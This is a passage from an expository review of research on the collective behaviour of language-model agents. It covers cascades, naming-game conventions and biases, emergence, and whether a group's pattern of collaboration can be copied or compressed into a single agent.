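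The researchers ran this with four posts on three kinds of network. Two had random links, with an average of 2 contacts per agent in one and 5 in the other. In the third, most agents had 3 to 5 contacts, but a few hubs had far more, up to 155. Both the post and the network affected how far a cascade spread. On the network with hubs, the percentage of agents who had to share a post initially for it to reach half of the agents ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, depending on the post.

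To forecast these cascades, Baumann and Starnini measured the response function $f(m,k)$, the probability that an agent shares when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have. They gave a single agent each prompt 200 times, for every number of contacts that occurred in the networks. The probability depended on the number of contacts as well as the fraction that had shared. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, it was at most 0.01, but when 20 of 100 had, it was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed only about 10%.

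The wording of the post mattered most when an agent had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts shared a post, the agent shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" with probability 0.82 and each of the other posts with probability at most 0.23. Even changing "Migration must be limited" to "Migration must be stopped" increased how many contacts had to share the post before an agent did, for most total numbers of contacts.

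An agent may get the question several times, so its chance of having shared by the end is higher than its chance of saying YES once. If $m$ of its contacts end up sharing, the chance that it has shared too is

$$F_{\text{eff}}(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m}\left(1 - f(m',k)\right)$$

For example, if the chances of sharing with one, two and three sharing contacts were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an agent whose exposure reached three would have shared with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$, or about 0.50. The researchers used $F_{\text{eff}}$ in a mean-field theory of cascades on networks. They also ran simulations in which they replaced each model call with a random draw from $f$.

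Both methods predicted the real cascades well, including how many initial sharers it took to tip the network. Once the researchers had measured $f$, they could forecast cascades in another network with the same range of contacts without further queries.

They then tried forecasts that left out the number of contacts. One averaged the measured responses at each fraction $m/k$, giving each number of contacts equal weight. On the network with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts were only 11% of the population but supplied 94% of the weight in this average. Since these agents share more readily, the forecast predicted that cascades would start with almost no initial sharers, but they needed between 4% and 13%. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the forecast instead missed a cascade that reached about 73% of the agents. Another forecast, which gave every agent the response measured with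 155 contacts to imitate a test in one large group, usually did even worse.

Baumann and Starnini show that no factor based on the network alone can correct the error from using the average response. This error grows as the numbers of contacts become more unequal. But on the same network, it differed by a factor of about two between posts, even when responses to those posts depended on the number of contacts to nearly the same degree. The error depends on the situations that agents meet as the cascade spreads, and these vary with the post.

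The success of the full forecast is less surprising than it may look, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Their agents had no memory and made a single yes-or-no choice, and for a given post only $m$ and $k$ varied in the prompt, so measuring $f(m,k)$ captured everything that could affect a decision. Even so, one post, about defunding the police, spread slightly earlier than its measured response predicted. Measurement error might explain this, since 200 queries leave some uncertainty at every point and small errors matter most near a tipping point. The failed forecasts are more informative, because they show that a researcher who tested the model carefully, but in a group of the wrong size, would have got the outcome badly wrong.

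### Which groups a test of one agent can forecast

In all the successful forecasts, a few numbers could summarise whatever affected an agent's choice, and the researchers could test the agent at every value of those numbers. The choice depended on the balance of opinion in De Marzo's experiments, on the last five rounds in the naming game, and on $m$ and $k$ in the cascades. The agents also chose between two options, and fixed rules determined what each agent could see. For groups like these, researchers can now use tests of a single agent to predict the probabilities of the outcomes. If the group is large and isn't close to a tipping point, they can often predict the outcome itself.

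In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a way to judge beforehand whether such a shortcut will work. His method replaces every agent with one simple average agent fitted to the model's answers. The forecast improves as the group grows if all agents react to the same figure, such as a national inflation rate, because their individual errors cancel. If they react to their own communities or neighbours, some error remains however large the group is.

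For example, suppose half the agents following the invented rule see a share of 0.2 holding A and the other half see 0.4. They adopt A with probabilities 0.06 and 0.31, which average 0.18, but an agent that sees the average share, 0.3, adopts it with probability 0.16. Adding more agents doesn't remove the difference. Itkin tested his scheme on eight published simulations, mostly with answers from DeepSeek's model, and it correctly predicted how the error changed with group size in all but two cases. Both exceptions involved a strongly curved response like the invented rule's.

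Itkin also found that a forecast can come true for reasons unrelated to the agents. One of the simulations, a model economy called EconAgent, had reproduced Okun's law, the link between unemployment and economic output. He got the same result from agents that followed a fixed policy and didn't react to anything. A match with the group's behaviour is evidence for a response function only if a wrong one would not have matched.

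Written messages make forecasting much harder. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, that discussed a mathematics problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise, and its prompt sorted incoming messages by whether they came from friendly or unfriendly connections. The researchers fitted a formula like De Marzo's to these groups and tested it on questions they had not used to fit it. Given only the opening opinions, the formula predicted later opinions with 61–77% accuracy, on a measure that gives equal weight to changed and unchanged opinions. Assuming that no agent changed its opinion scored roughly 53–65%.

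That is a real improvement, but the researchers fitted the formula to how agents behaved in groups, so it isn't a forecast from tests of single agents. The formula also uses only which side each sender was on and ignores what the messages said. Some of the remaining error may come from this, and some from chance. When the researchers ran the same group four times, changing only the random draws, the runs often ended differently. The formula was much better at predicting the mix of outcomes over many groups. Its estimates of how often each type of outcome occurred were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

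Measuring an agent's response to every possible memory quickly becomes impractical as memories get longer. In the naming game, an agent that remembers five rounds has 1,365 possible memories, one that remembers ten has about 1.4 million, and one that remembers twenty has more than a trillion. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries for each post even though their agents had no memory. The agents that kept notes on a simulated island, or built up shared stores of texts, had far richer contexts than any of these, and their actions changed what they and others would later read. None of the forecasting studies covered such a group.

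Measuring every possible context may not be necessary, since many differences between contexts probably have little effect on what an agent does. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding one variable at a time, first the agent's persona and then its history, until the forecast matches the group's behaviour. Nobody knows how many variables this would take for agents that write freely to one another and choose whom to write to. Until someone finds out, the only reliable way to learn what such a group will do is to run it, preferably many times.

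## Conventions and biases that isolated agents do not show

Tests of a single agent can predict how a group will behave only if they cover the situations the group will produce. The usual bias test doesn't, because it counts a model's answers to a question asked without any history. In one well-studied game, a model tested this way shows no measurable preference between two letters, yet groups of its instances settle on the same letter every time. Such results are the best experimental evidence that a group adds something to its members.

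### How the naming game works

Researchers use the naming game to study how a population can agree on a word when nobody chooses it for them. In the basic version, every agent starts with an empty list of words. At each step, the program picks a speaker and a hearer at random. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer also has the word, both delete all other words from their lists. Otherwise, the hearer adds the word to its list.

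Suppose the speaker's list holds "blik" and "tov" and the hearer's holds only "tov". If the speaker utters "tov", both keep just that word. If it utters "blik", the hearer adds it to its list. Across a population, the number of different words grows and then shrinks until only one is left, and it can be any of them because the rules treat all words the same.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced these simple agents with language models. (All three later worked on the study that recorded a model's response to all 1,365 possible memories.) Their standard group had 24 instances of one model, and the words they could choose from were ten letters of the alphabet. Each interaction went as follows.

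1. The program picked two agents at random.
2. It gave each agent a prompt with the rules, the ten letters in random order, and the agent's last five rounds, including both players' choices and the points.
3. Each agent chose a letter.
4. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.
5. The program added the result to both agents' memories.

The prompt described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and never mentioned a population. An agent could earn points by matching its current partner, but nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group.

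The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the groups came to use a single letter, though those running Llama 2 took longest. With Llama 3, groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters. With the full alphabet they settled on A, which is unsurprising because single agents overwhelmingly chose A before they had any history.

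### A bias that appears only with a history

To look for biases that single agents don't show, Flint Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to two letters, Q and M. They asked single agents with empty memories to choose, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each of the other models. No model had a statistically significant preference. They then ran 40 groups of each model. All 40 groups settled on M with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, as did 36 with Llama 2 and 26 with Claude. The Claude result is weak evidence on its own, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

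Llama 3 chose M in only 2,435 of its 5,000 tests as a single agent, slightly less than half, yet M won every time in groups. Simulations of the basic naming game do amplify small preferences, but the single agents showed no preference for M that the group could have amplified.

The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by recording how an agent chose after each possible short history. In the second round, an agent nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch. Averaged over the possible histories, it chose M 48.7% of the time, still not a significant preference.

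The preference appeared in the third round. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. A model that treated the letters alike would give the same figure in both cases. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the agent chose M 56.3% of the time. From then on, agents more often met partners who chose M, so choosing M led to more matches, and agents repeated the choices that had matched.

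The agents lacked the group's bias only while their memories were empty. Every agent's response function already favoured M after certain histories, and putting two made-up rounds into a single agent's prompt would reveal this. The group produced those histories and determined how often each occurred. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". It can still be deduced here from how an agent responds to two rounds of history, though testing only one round would have led to a forecast of the wrong letter.

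Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to cause this bias. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training chose between two random strings almost evenly at first, but by the second round it chose one of them 63% of the time.

The later study by Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Some groups strengthened a preference that single agents had, some reversed it, and some developed a preference where single agents had none. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

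### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group has a convention, a few agents that never change their choice may be able to replace it. To test this, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful rounds of one letter, then introduced a minority that always chose the other letter. They enlarged the minority until the whole group switched.

| Model | Size of group | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
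|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |

The threshold for replacing a convention ranged from 2% of the group (1 of 48) to 67% (16 of 24). Experiments with people have put it at about 25%. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Still, within each of the three Llama models, replacing M took more agents than replacing Q, although all the agents started in agreement in both cases.

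The zero for Llama 3.1 means that a group whose agents all remembered only Q switched to M without any committed agents. The experimenters had set up those memories, and none of the 40 groups that started with empty memories had settled on Q.

Single agents' responses suggest how the switch could happen. After two successful rounds with Q, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M about 1.1% of the time, but after two successful rounds with M it chose Q only 0.1% of the time. In a group of 24, agents would therefore try M fairly often after succeeding with Q. M could then spread, because an agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner playing M switched to M 93.6% of the time. This is only a plausible mechanism, since these figures come from agents with one or two rounds in memory and the agents in the group remembered five.

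### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models had probably read about such games in training. If so, the agents may have agreed by reproducing what the literature says players do. Researchers call it data leakage when a model's training data already contains the material it is tested on.

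Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted how the game would end. GPT-4.1, for instance, answered that play would almost always converge on a single action.

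They also argue that convergence is trivial because the simulation's code, like the basic naming game, keeps only the matched word after a success. This objection seems weaker because, as the paper describes the game, every prompt still includes the full list of letters, so the tendency to repeat a match comes from the model's answers. A rule that treats all letters alike also can't explain why groups settle on M rather than Q.

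Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that GPT-4.1 was describing a game between two players. They asked several models whether each was facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. Sticking with the first letter that matches makes sense in a two-player game, but it can prevent agreement in a population, because different pairs will match on different letters and hold on to them. For the group to agree, some agents have to give up a letter that has worked.

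The reply also uses the committed minorities as evidence. If the models were following a script to keep a successful convention, a minority should not be able to overturn it, and the Llama 3.1 groups should certainly not have abandoned Q by themselves. The reply adds that the favoured letter and the strength of the bias vary between models, which would be odd if all of them were recalling the same literature.

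These are good arguments against the claim that the models were recalling a fixed outcome. They are less effective against a more modest version of the objection, that training taught the models a general rule such as "repeat what worked, otherwise copy your partner". Agents that mostly follow this rule could agree on a convention and give way to a stubborn minority. But the rule does not favor any particular letter, so it does not explain the collective bias.

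Both explanations predict convergence, so observing it can't separate them. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a new game or controlling what the model reads in training. A clean way to do the second would be to train two models on the same text, except that one never sees anything about coordination games or social conventions. If groups of that model still agreed and still favoured particular letters, those results would not depend on having that material in the training text. A simpler test would keep the familiar game but change a rule so that the textbook answer becomes wrong, for example by penalising the use of the same letter three times running. A model reproducing the standard advice would keep repeating its letter, while one using the rules in the prompt would change. This test could not show how the model acquired the ability to use those rules.

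Even if Barrie and Törnberg are right, their objection is mainly about where the agents' responses come from. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes the experiment as evidence that models develop conventions the way people do. Barrie and Törnberg note that people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. Their objection matters less for whether tests of isolated agents reveal what a group will do, because all of a model's responses come from its training in some way, and M still wins in groups whose members begin with no preference for it.

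### Readable strategies with unpredictable results

The opacity of language models may not be the only reason groups of them are hard to predict. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed most of it in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked a model to describe a strategy for a game in plain language, then had the same model turn the description into a short computer program. These programs played the game, so anyone could read exactly what each player would do.

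The three games were social dilemmas, in which each player gains by being selfish but everybody loses if too many are. Players paid into a common fund, tried to contribute enough between them to prevent a disaster, or harvested a resource that regrows. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players learned only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini produced 9,216 strategies in total. Half the prompts asked for a strategy with the group's interest in mind ("altruistic", for example) and half for one that put the player first.

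The disaster game shows most clearly why reading the programs isn't enough. A player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 point. If at least half the $n$ players contribute, everybody receives 2 points. With $n_c$ contributors, the group's total for a round is therefore

$$U = (n - n_c) + \begin{cases} 2n & \text{if } n_c \ge n/2 \\ 0 & \text{if } n_c < n/2 \end{cases}$$

A group of 256 earns a total of 129 points if 127 players contribute and 640 if 128 do. Falling one contributor short is the worst possible result, worse even than nobody contributing. Someone could read the code of 255 players and still not know whether the group would do very well or very badly.

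A program that reacts to others can also behave differently in different groups without any change to its code. Suppose a program contributes in the first round, and in each later round if at least half the group contributed in the previous one. Two copies grouped with two players who never contribute will contribute in all 20 rounds. One copy grouped with three such players will contribute only in the first.

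Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy one another. After several games, each user compared results with a randomly chosen user, and was more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if that user had scored higher. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the groups did badly, probably in part because contributors get back less as groups grow. In the common-fund game, the program doubles each contribution and divides it equally among all players, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64.

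The models were not running while the games were played, and the players couldn't talk to one another, so this setting is much simpler than a group of agents with a shared folder. Its simplicity rules out hidden reasoning and secret messages during play as explanations for why the result depended on who was in the group.

### Coordination through artefacts

In the harvesting game, players affect one another through the shared resource, which preserves the effects of earlier harvests. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, the resource is gone for good, and the later rounds are worthless even if every player would then hold back.

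Agents can also leave traces that help others. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes such traces as a coordination memory, as in the stigmergy of social insects. In *TerraLingua*, agents have limited lifespans, but the texts they write remain, and later agents can build on them. The simulations produced cooperative norms, a division of labour, attempts at governance and branching families of texts.

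A group with more agents also makes more attempts, so a fair test has to give isolated agents just as many. Envisioning's reference entry *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes such a comparison in a project of the same name by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT. Hundreds of initially identical agents built lasting objects in a shared space, and the researchers compared them with a strong baseline that kept the best results of many isolated searches. According to Envisioning, the societies developed a broader and more resilient range of technologies, but isolated search remained competitive at producing the single strongest one. This second-hand summary deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the benefit of sharing depends on the task, and someone who wants one excellent object might do as well with many agents working alone.

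A group's habits can also outlast the texts that carry them. In their groups with decaying stores, Jones and Hauert found coherent patterns that lasted longer than individual entries. The weights may explain some of this, since they would tend to produce similar texts from similar prompts. But the weights alone don't explain why groups of the same models kept records differently. The likeliest explanation is that agents read old entries and wrote new ones in the same style before the old ones disappeared.

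### Weak and strong emergence

Researchers often call results like these emergent, but they mean different things by the word. Flint Ashery and colleagues use it for coordination across a population that arises from local interactions, with no central authority. Their groups clearly meet that definition, as would a crowd that forms a queue, but a group can meet it whether or not its behavior follows from its parts.

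Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. In Mark Bedau's account, a property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions, but one can derive it only by simulating them. David Chalmers calls a property strongly emergent if it can't be deduced, even in principle, from all the facts about the parts. He regards consciousness as the one clear example.

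The evidence supports weak emergence. The simulations that Flint and colleagues built from recorded responses closely matched the real groups. If groups could produce behaviour that didn't follow from their members' responses, the simulations should have differed from the real groups. The social dilemmas are an even clearer case, since running the programs gives the result and nothing else could affect it.

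Strong emergence is also doubtful here on general grounds, because all facts about the group's outputs can in principle be deduced from the update rule for its joint state, together with the starting state, the random draws, the order of calls and the inputs from outside. This doesn't settle whether a group could have experiences, because that isn't a fact about outputs. None of these experiments bears on that question either.

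Bedau's definition fits some groups better than others. When a mean-field equation predicts how a very large group behaves, nobody has to simulate each agent, but one usually still has to work through the equation step by step, which means following the interactions in averaged form. No such shortcut exists for a small naming-game group or for agents that write freely into a shared store.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set almost the opposite standard to Bedau's. For them, a system shows emergence only if a shorter, higher-level description still predicts what it will do. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from quantities such as mass and pressure without tracking each molecule. By this standard, the case for emergence is strongest in the simplest groups, the opinion groups of De Marzo and colleagues, because a curve with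 two fitted numbers described groups of 20 to 500 agents. Nobody has shown anything comparable for the groups that look most like societies, which communicate through texts they leave behind, so emergence in those groups is still unproven.

On either definition, emergence is compatible with the claim that a group consists of model outputs and their effects. But emergence counts against inferring from that claim that a group can't surprise anyone who has tested its members.

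### Where a convention is stored

Suppose a group of 24 Llama 3 agents has settled on M. Each agent's context contains five rounds in which the agent and a partner both chose M, but it doesn't include the fact that the whole group uses M, or even that there is a group.

If one agent lost its memory, it would choose Q about half the time. When it did, it would usually fail to match its partner and switch to M, so the convention would survive. If all 24 agents lost their memories, the convention would be gone, even though their weights had not changed. A Llama 3 group would probably settle on M again, but a group of Claude agents that had used M might well settle on Q. The weights make some conventions more likely than others, and the agents' contexts together determine which one the group has now.

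When agents use a shared store, it can contain much more about the group than any one agent's context does, but it doesn't contain everything. Two groups with identical files would behave differently if only one group's agents had read them. The group's full state is spread over the store and all the contexts, and no agent has access to all of it.

An experimenter with complete logs does have access, and can edit the records and rerun the group to see what changes. Najarro and colleagues consider this a major advantage of studying agents that communicate in ordinary language. They also suggest asking the agents about the group's behaviour, which is less reliable. Models given the naming game's prompt answered that they had one opponent, and a member of a population of 200 would have had no more information than the prompt contained.

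## Whether a pattern of collaboration can be copied

Step 3 of the deflationary argument includes a claim about copying, that anyone who supplies the same weights and contexts can reproduce what a group does. One can extend this claim into a separate argument about collaboration:

1. Weights and contexts are data, and a computer can copy data exactly.
2. The weights and contexts of a group's members determine how the group collaborates.
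3. So anyone who copies the weights and contexts also copies the way of collaborating.
4. So the way of collaborating lies in the individual agents and goes wherever they go.

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that companies staffed by AIs could copy entire successful teams as well as their best individual workers, which is close to the third line. His claim is about business, and it can be true even if the fourth line is false.

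In ordinary models, weights and contexts are data. But they alone don't determine what a group does, which also depends on things such as the order in which the models are called. *AI: the swarm is here*, a commentary on groups of agents, similarly includes memory, tools, communication channels, incentives, network structure and other models among the things researchers should study.

How much a person has to copy depends on the purpose. An investigator may want to replay the same events step by step. A researcher who suspects those events were a fluke wants new runs that behave like the original on average. A company that admires how a group works may want other agents, perhaps running other models, to work that way on a different job.

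| What to copy | To replay the group exactly | To get the same behaviour on average | To carry its way of working elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same at every call | The same, or others that respond alike | Often different |
| Contexts | The same at the start | Alike in whatever the agents react to | The instructions and notes that sustain the way of working |
| Shared store | The same at the start | Alike in whatever the agents react to | The rules for using it, and perhaps some entries |
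| Random draws | The same | New ones with the same probabilities | New |
| Timing | The same order of calls | The same method of scheduling calls | A schedule that suits the new job |
| Outside responses | Recorded and played back | From sources that behave alike | New |

### Replaying a group

A replay from the beginning needs only the starting contexts, because the group recomputes the later ones as it runs. A replay from the middle needs every agent's context, the shared store and any unread messages, all saved at the same moment. Suppose agent A has asked agent B for a file. If a program saved A after it sent the request, but saved B and the inboxes before the request arrived, the restored A would wait for a reply to a request that no longer exists.

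Outside responses are harder to copy. An operator can record a website's responses and replay them, but this works only while the copied agents send the same requests as the originals. The recording has no response to a different request, and the live website may have changed.

Now suppose the operator reproduces everything except the random draws. Each move, such as a command or a message, then has some probability of recurring. If a run has $n$ moves, and each recurs with probability $p$ when all the earlier ones have recurred, the whole sequence recurs with probability $p^n$. For 200 moves and a probability of 0.99,

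$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$$

so the group repeats its exact course only about 13% of the time. In a long run, the first different move would come at about the hundredth on average. With a probability of 0.999 per move, the whole sequence of 200 would recur 82% of the time, and with 0.9 it would recur less than once in a billion attempts.

A changed move need not change the way of working. Suppose agents post finished work on a board for others to check, and this practice breaks down only if more than five of the 200 moves go wrong. If every move has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one error doesn't make others more likely, the practice survives with probability

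$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.01^k \times 0.99^{200-k} \approx 0.98$$

The same group would therefore keep its practice 98% of the time but repeat its exact moves 13% of the time. Other features of a group can depend on a single move. In the earlier example of two agents and one job, swapping two calls changed which agent did the work.

### Matching a group on average

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gives an exact standard for this kind of copy. If $M$ is the original group and $M'$ the copy, then for every task $\tau$ and output $y$,

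$$P_M(y \mid \tau) = P_{M'}(y \mid \tau)$$

Comparing one run of the original group with one run of the copy can't establish whether the pattern was copied. In the naming game, 26 of 40 groups of Claude agents settled on M. If the true rate is 65%, two runs of the same setup would end on different letters about 45% of the time. A researcher who saw only those two runs might wrongly conclude that the copy had failed.

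The problem is worse for a group that ran only once, since nobody knows how often the original setup would produce the same behaviour. If ten faithful copies all fail to show it, the researcher can be fairly confident only that the setup produces it less than about 26% of the time.

### Folding a group into one agent

Li also tested whether a single agent could replace a group. The method, which Li calls compilation, breaks each agent's role into abilities, such as checking a calculation. Each ability becomes a skill, with a short description that the model uses to select it, instructions for carrying it out and, if necessary, an outside tool. The instructions also include the hand-overs between the original agents, so that each skill produces its result in the form the next one needs.

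Li did this with three small groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each hand-picked to suit its task. In the group for school mathematics, one agent broke a problem into parts, another solved it and a third checked the solution. After compilation, one model call did the work of three or four. Accuracy went from 94% to 92% on the mathematics and from 84% to 88% on questions that required combining several facts. It stayed at 100% on programming, but Li counted a program as correct if its syntax was valid, so that result is weak evidence. On average, the single agent used 53.7% fewer tokens and took 49.5% less time.

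Li calls these copies faithful, but similar accuracy doesn't meet the paper's own standard, since two systems can both solve 92% of the problems and fail on different ones.

According to Li, a group of agents has a faithful single-agent version only if their exchanges can be put in sequence, they share one history with nothing private, and they all run the same model. A writer and a critic who take turns can meet these conditions, but debates, agents with private information, and agents that try the same problem independently do not.

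Suppose three agents work on a problem separately and each has a 30% chance of solving it. The probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. If a single agent makes three attempts in one context and keeps repeating its first mistake, its chance remains 30%. The weights and the number of attempts are the same, so the group's advantage comes from its separate contexts.

*The Illusion of the Swarm*, a blog post that generally favours merging agents that run on the same model into one, makes an exception for reviewers that must be independent. A single agent could follow both the author's and the reviewer's instructions, but it would start its review with the author's reasoning already in its context.

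Folding a larger group creates another problem, because the single agent has to choose among more skills. Li tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but their accuracy declined beyond 30 and was about 20% at 200. For a library of $N$ skills, Li fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

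where $\alpha$ is the accuracy with few skills, $\kappa$ is the number of skills at which half of that accuracy is gone, and $\gamma$ measures how steeply it falls. The halfway point was about 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. *The Illusion of the Swarm* treats 80 to 90 skills as the point where selection collapses, which is too generous. The fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini is already down to about 85% at 30 skills. Li describes the decline as a phase transition, but the curve looks fairly gradual.

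Much of the difficulty came from skills with similar descriptions. With 20 clearly different skills, the models always chose correctly, but replacing half of them with similar ones reduced accuracy by 18–30%. In large libraries, letting the model choose a category first and then a skill within it recovered much of the loss, raising GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%. Newer models may well cope with more skills, and the three groups that Li folded needed only three or four. How well folding works for a large group is still unknown.

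### Training one model on a group's exchanges

Another way to replace a group is to change one model's weights. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five agents with the same weights debate problems. In each round, every agent wrote out its reasoning after reading what the others had written in the previous round. The researchers kept solutions that reached the right answer, giving priority to those in which an agent had corrected itself after criticism. They then trained single models on these solutions, in some cases with rewards for individual steps of reasoning.

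The trained models did 4.8% better than a single agent without this training and slightly worse than the debating group. The average gain was 4–6% on problems like those in the training material, but only 1–3% on other material. Most of the trained models learned from a larger model, and the main comparisons don't include models trained on solutions that the larger model wrote alone, so some of the improvement may not come from the debates.

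*SMAGDi* (Aluru, Malik and Patankar, 2025) represented debates as graphs showing which reasoning steps influenced which others. Training on these graphs compressed a five-agent system with 40 billion weights into a single model with 6 billion that kept 88% of the system's accuracy.

In both projects, agents had to hold the debates before anyone could train a single model on them. The resulting model may have learned to check its steps and revise mistakes, but it doesn't contain five agents reading one another's work. Training copied only part of what the group could do, though that may be all a company wants, particularly for mathematics problems. Luo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that removing or disturbing a group's structure often reduces performance only slightly, which suggests that the style of reasoning matters more than who talks to whom. However, they studied only reasoning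 tasks and left tools and memory for later work. The structure probably matters more when agents have access to different files or can act on different systems.

### Moving a way of working to other tasks and models

*Heterogeneous Swarms* offers a way to compare how much the arrangement and the members matter in designed groups. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with ten versions of Google's Gemma-7B, each trained further on a different kind of material. A graph specified which models' answers would appear in which models' prompts. Their program then alternated between improving the graph and the weights.

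To improve the graph, the program ran the group with ten candidate graphs and shifted the candidates towards those that did best on the task. To improve the weights, it took the best graph and filled its positions with randomly chosen models, ten times over. If $f_j$ is the group's result in trial $j$ and $c_{ij}$ is the number of positions that model $i$ filled, the model's score was

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\sum_j c_{ij}\, f_j}{\sum_j c_{ij}}$$

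The program used these scores to adjust the models' weights, then returned to the graph.

This method beat all 15 alternatives on 11 of 12 tasks. The full method solved 48.1% of school mathematics problems, compared with 39.2% without the graph step and 36.3% without the weight step. Leaving out either step reduced performance on every task. Groups of ten different models also did 89% better on average than groups of one model repeated ten times, so copying the best member is a poor substitute for copying this kind of group.

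The finished groups also solved, on average, 18.1% of the problems that none of the original ten models could solve alone. Part of that success may come from the adjusted weights, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of collaboration.

Feng and colleagues optimised the graph and weights separately for each task. They didn't test whether a graph found for one task would work on another, or with models other than those it was optimised with. The division of labour differed between tasks, with more models solving parts of a problem when it was about networks and more commenting on earlier answers when it was a knowledge question. A graph would probably perform worse if transferred, but only a direct test could show how much worse.

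Even within a single group, the pattern of influence can change with the question. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, analyse debating agents with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how people change their opinions. If $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, the model can be written

$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\, x_i(0) + (1-s_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

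where $s_i$ measures how stubbornly the agent keeps its first opinion and $w_{ij}$ how much weight it gives to agent $j$. Bause and colleagues find that these numbers depend on the input. An agent might lead the discussion of a medical question and follow the others on a legal one. Someone who copied only the numbers from the medical discussion would have the wrong pattern for the legal one. A full copy has to include how the numbers change with the question.

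Changing the weights can also break a practice that depends on the old model's habits. Jones and Hauert's Gemini agents opened their inboxes far less often than the Claude agents did. If a group of Claude agents coordinated through inboxes, Gemini agents given the same files and instructions might fail to coordinate. An operator could add an instruction to check the inbox before every job, but that would be adapting the pattern to the new agents, and other differences might require other changes.

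### Teams of emulated minds

Writers discussed copying groups of minds well before language-model agents existed. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate human brains closely enough to do people's work. An operator could save an emulation at its most productive, start a copy whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman's talk abstract *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extends the point about easy copying to intelligent software in general.

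In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to reproduce through exact copies, usually of whole teams at once. One advantage is that the copied members would already know one another's habits. A member copied alone would remember colleagues who weren't there.

Hanson's *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* distinguishes teams from clans, which consist of copies of the same emulation. Members of a clan share abilities but may work in different teams and be loyal to those teams. The distinction is useful for language models too. A thousand instances with the same weights resemble a clan, but whether they work as a team depends on their contexts, the shared store and what they can do to one another's work.

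Shulman is particularly interested in superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Copies would begin with the same motives, but different experiences could change them. Members of a superorganism could prevent this by agreeing to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh copies. Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, separates this case for superorganisms among emulations from a more general argument that evolution favours them whenever their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Copying gives members the same initial motives, but those motives must also make them willing to act for the group.

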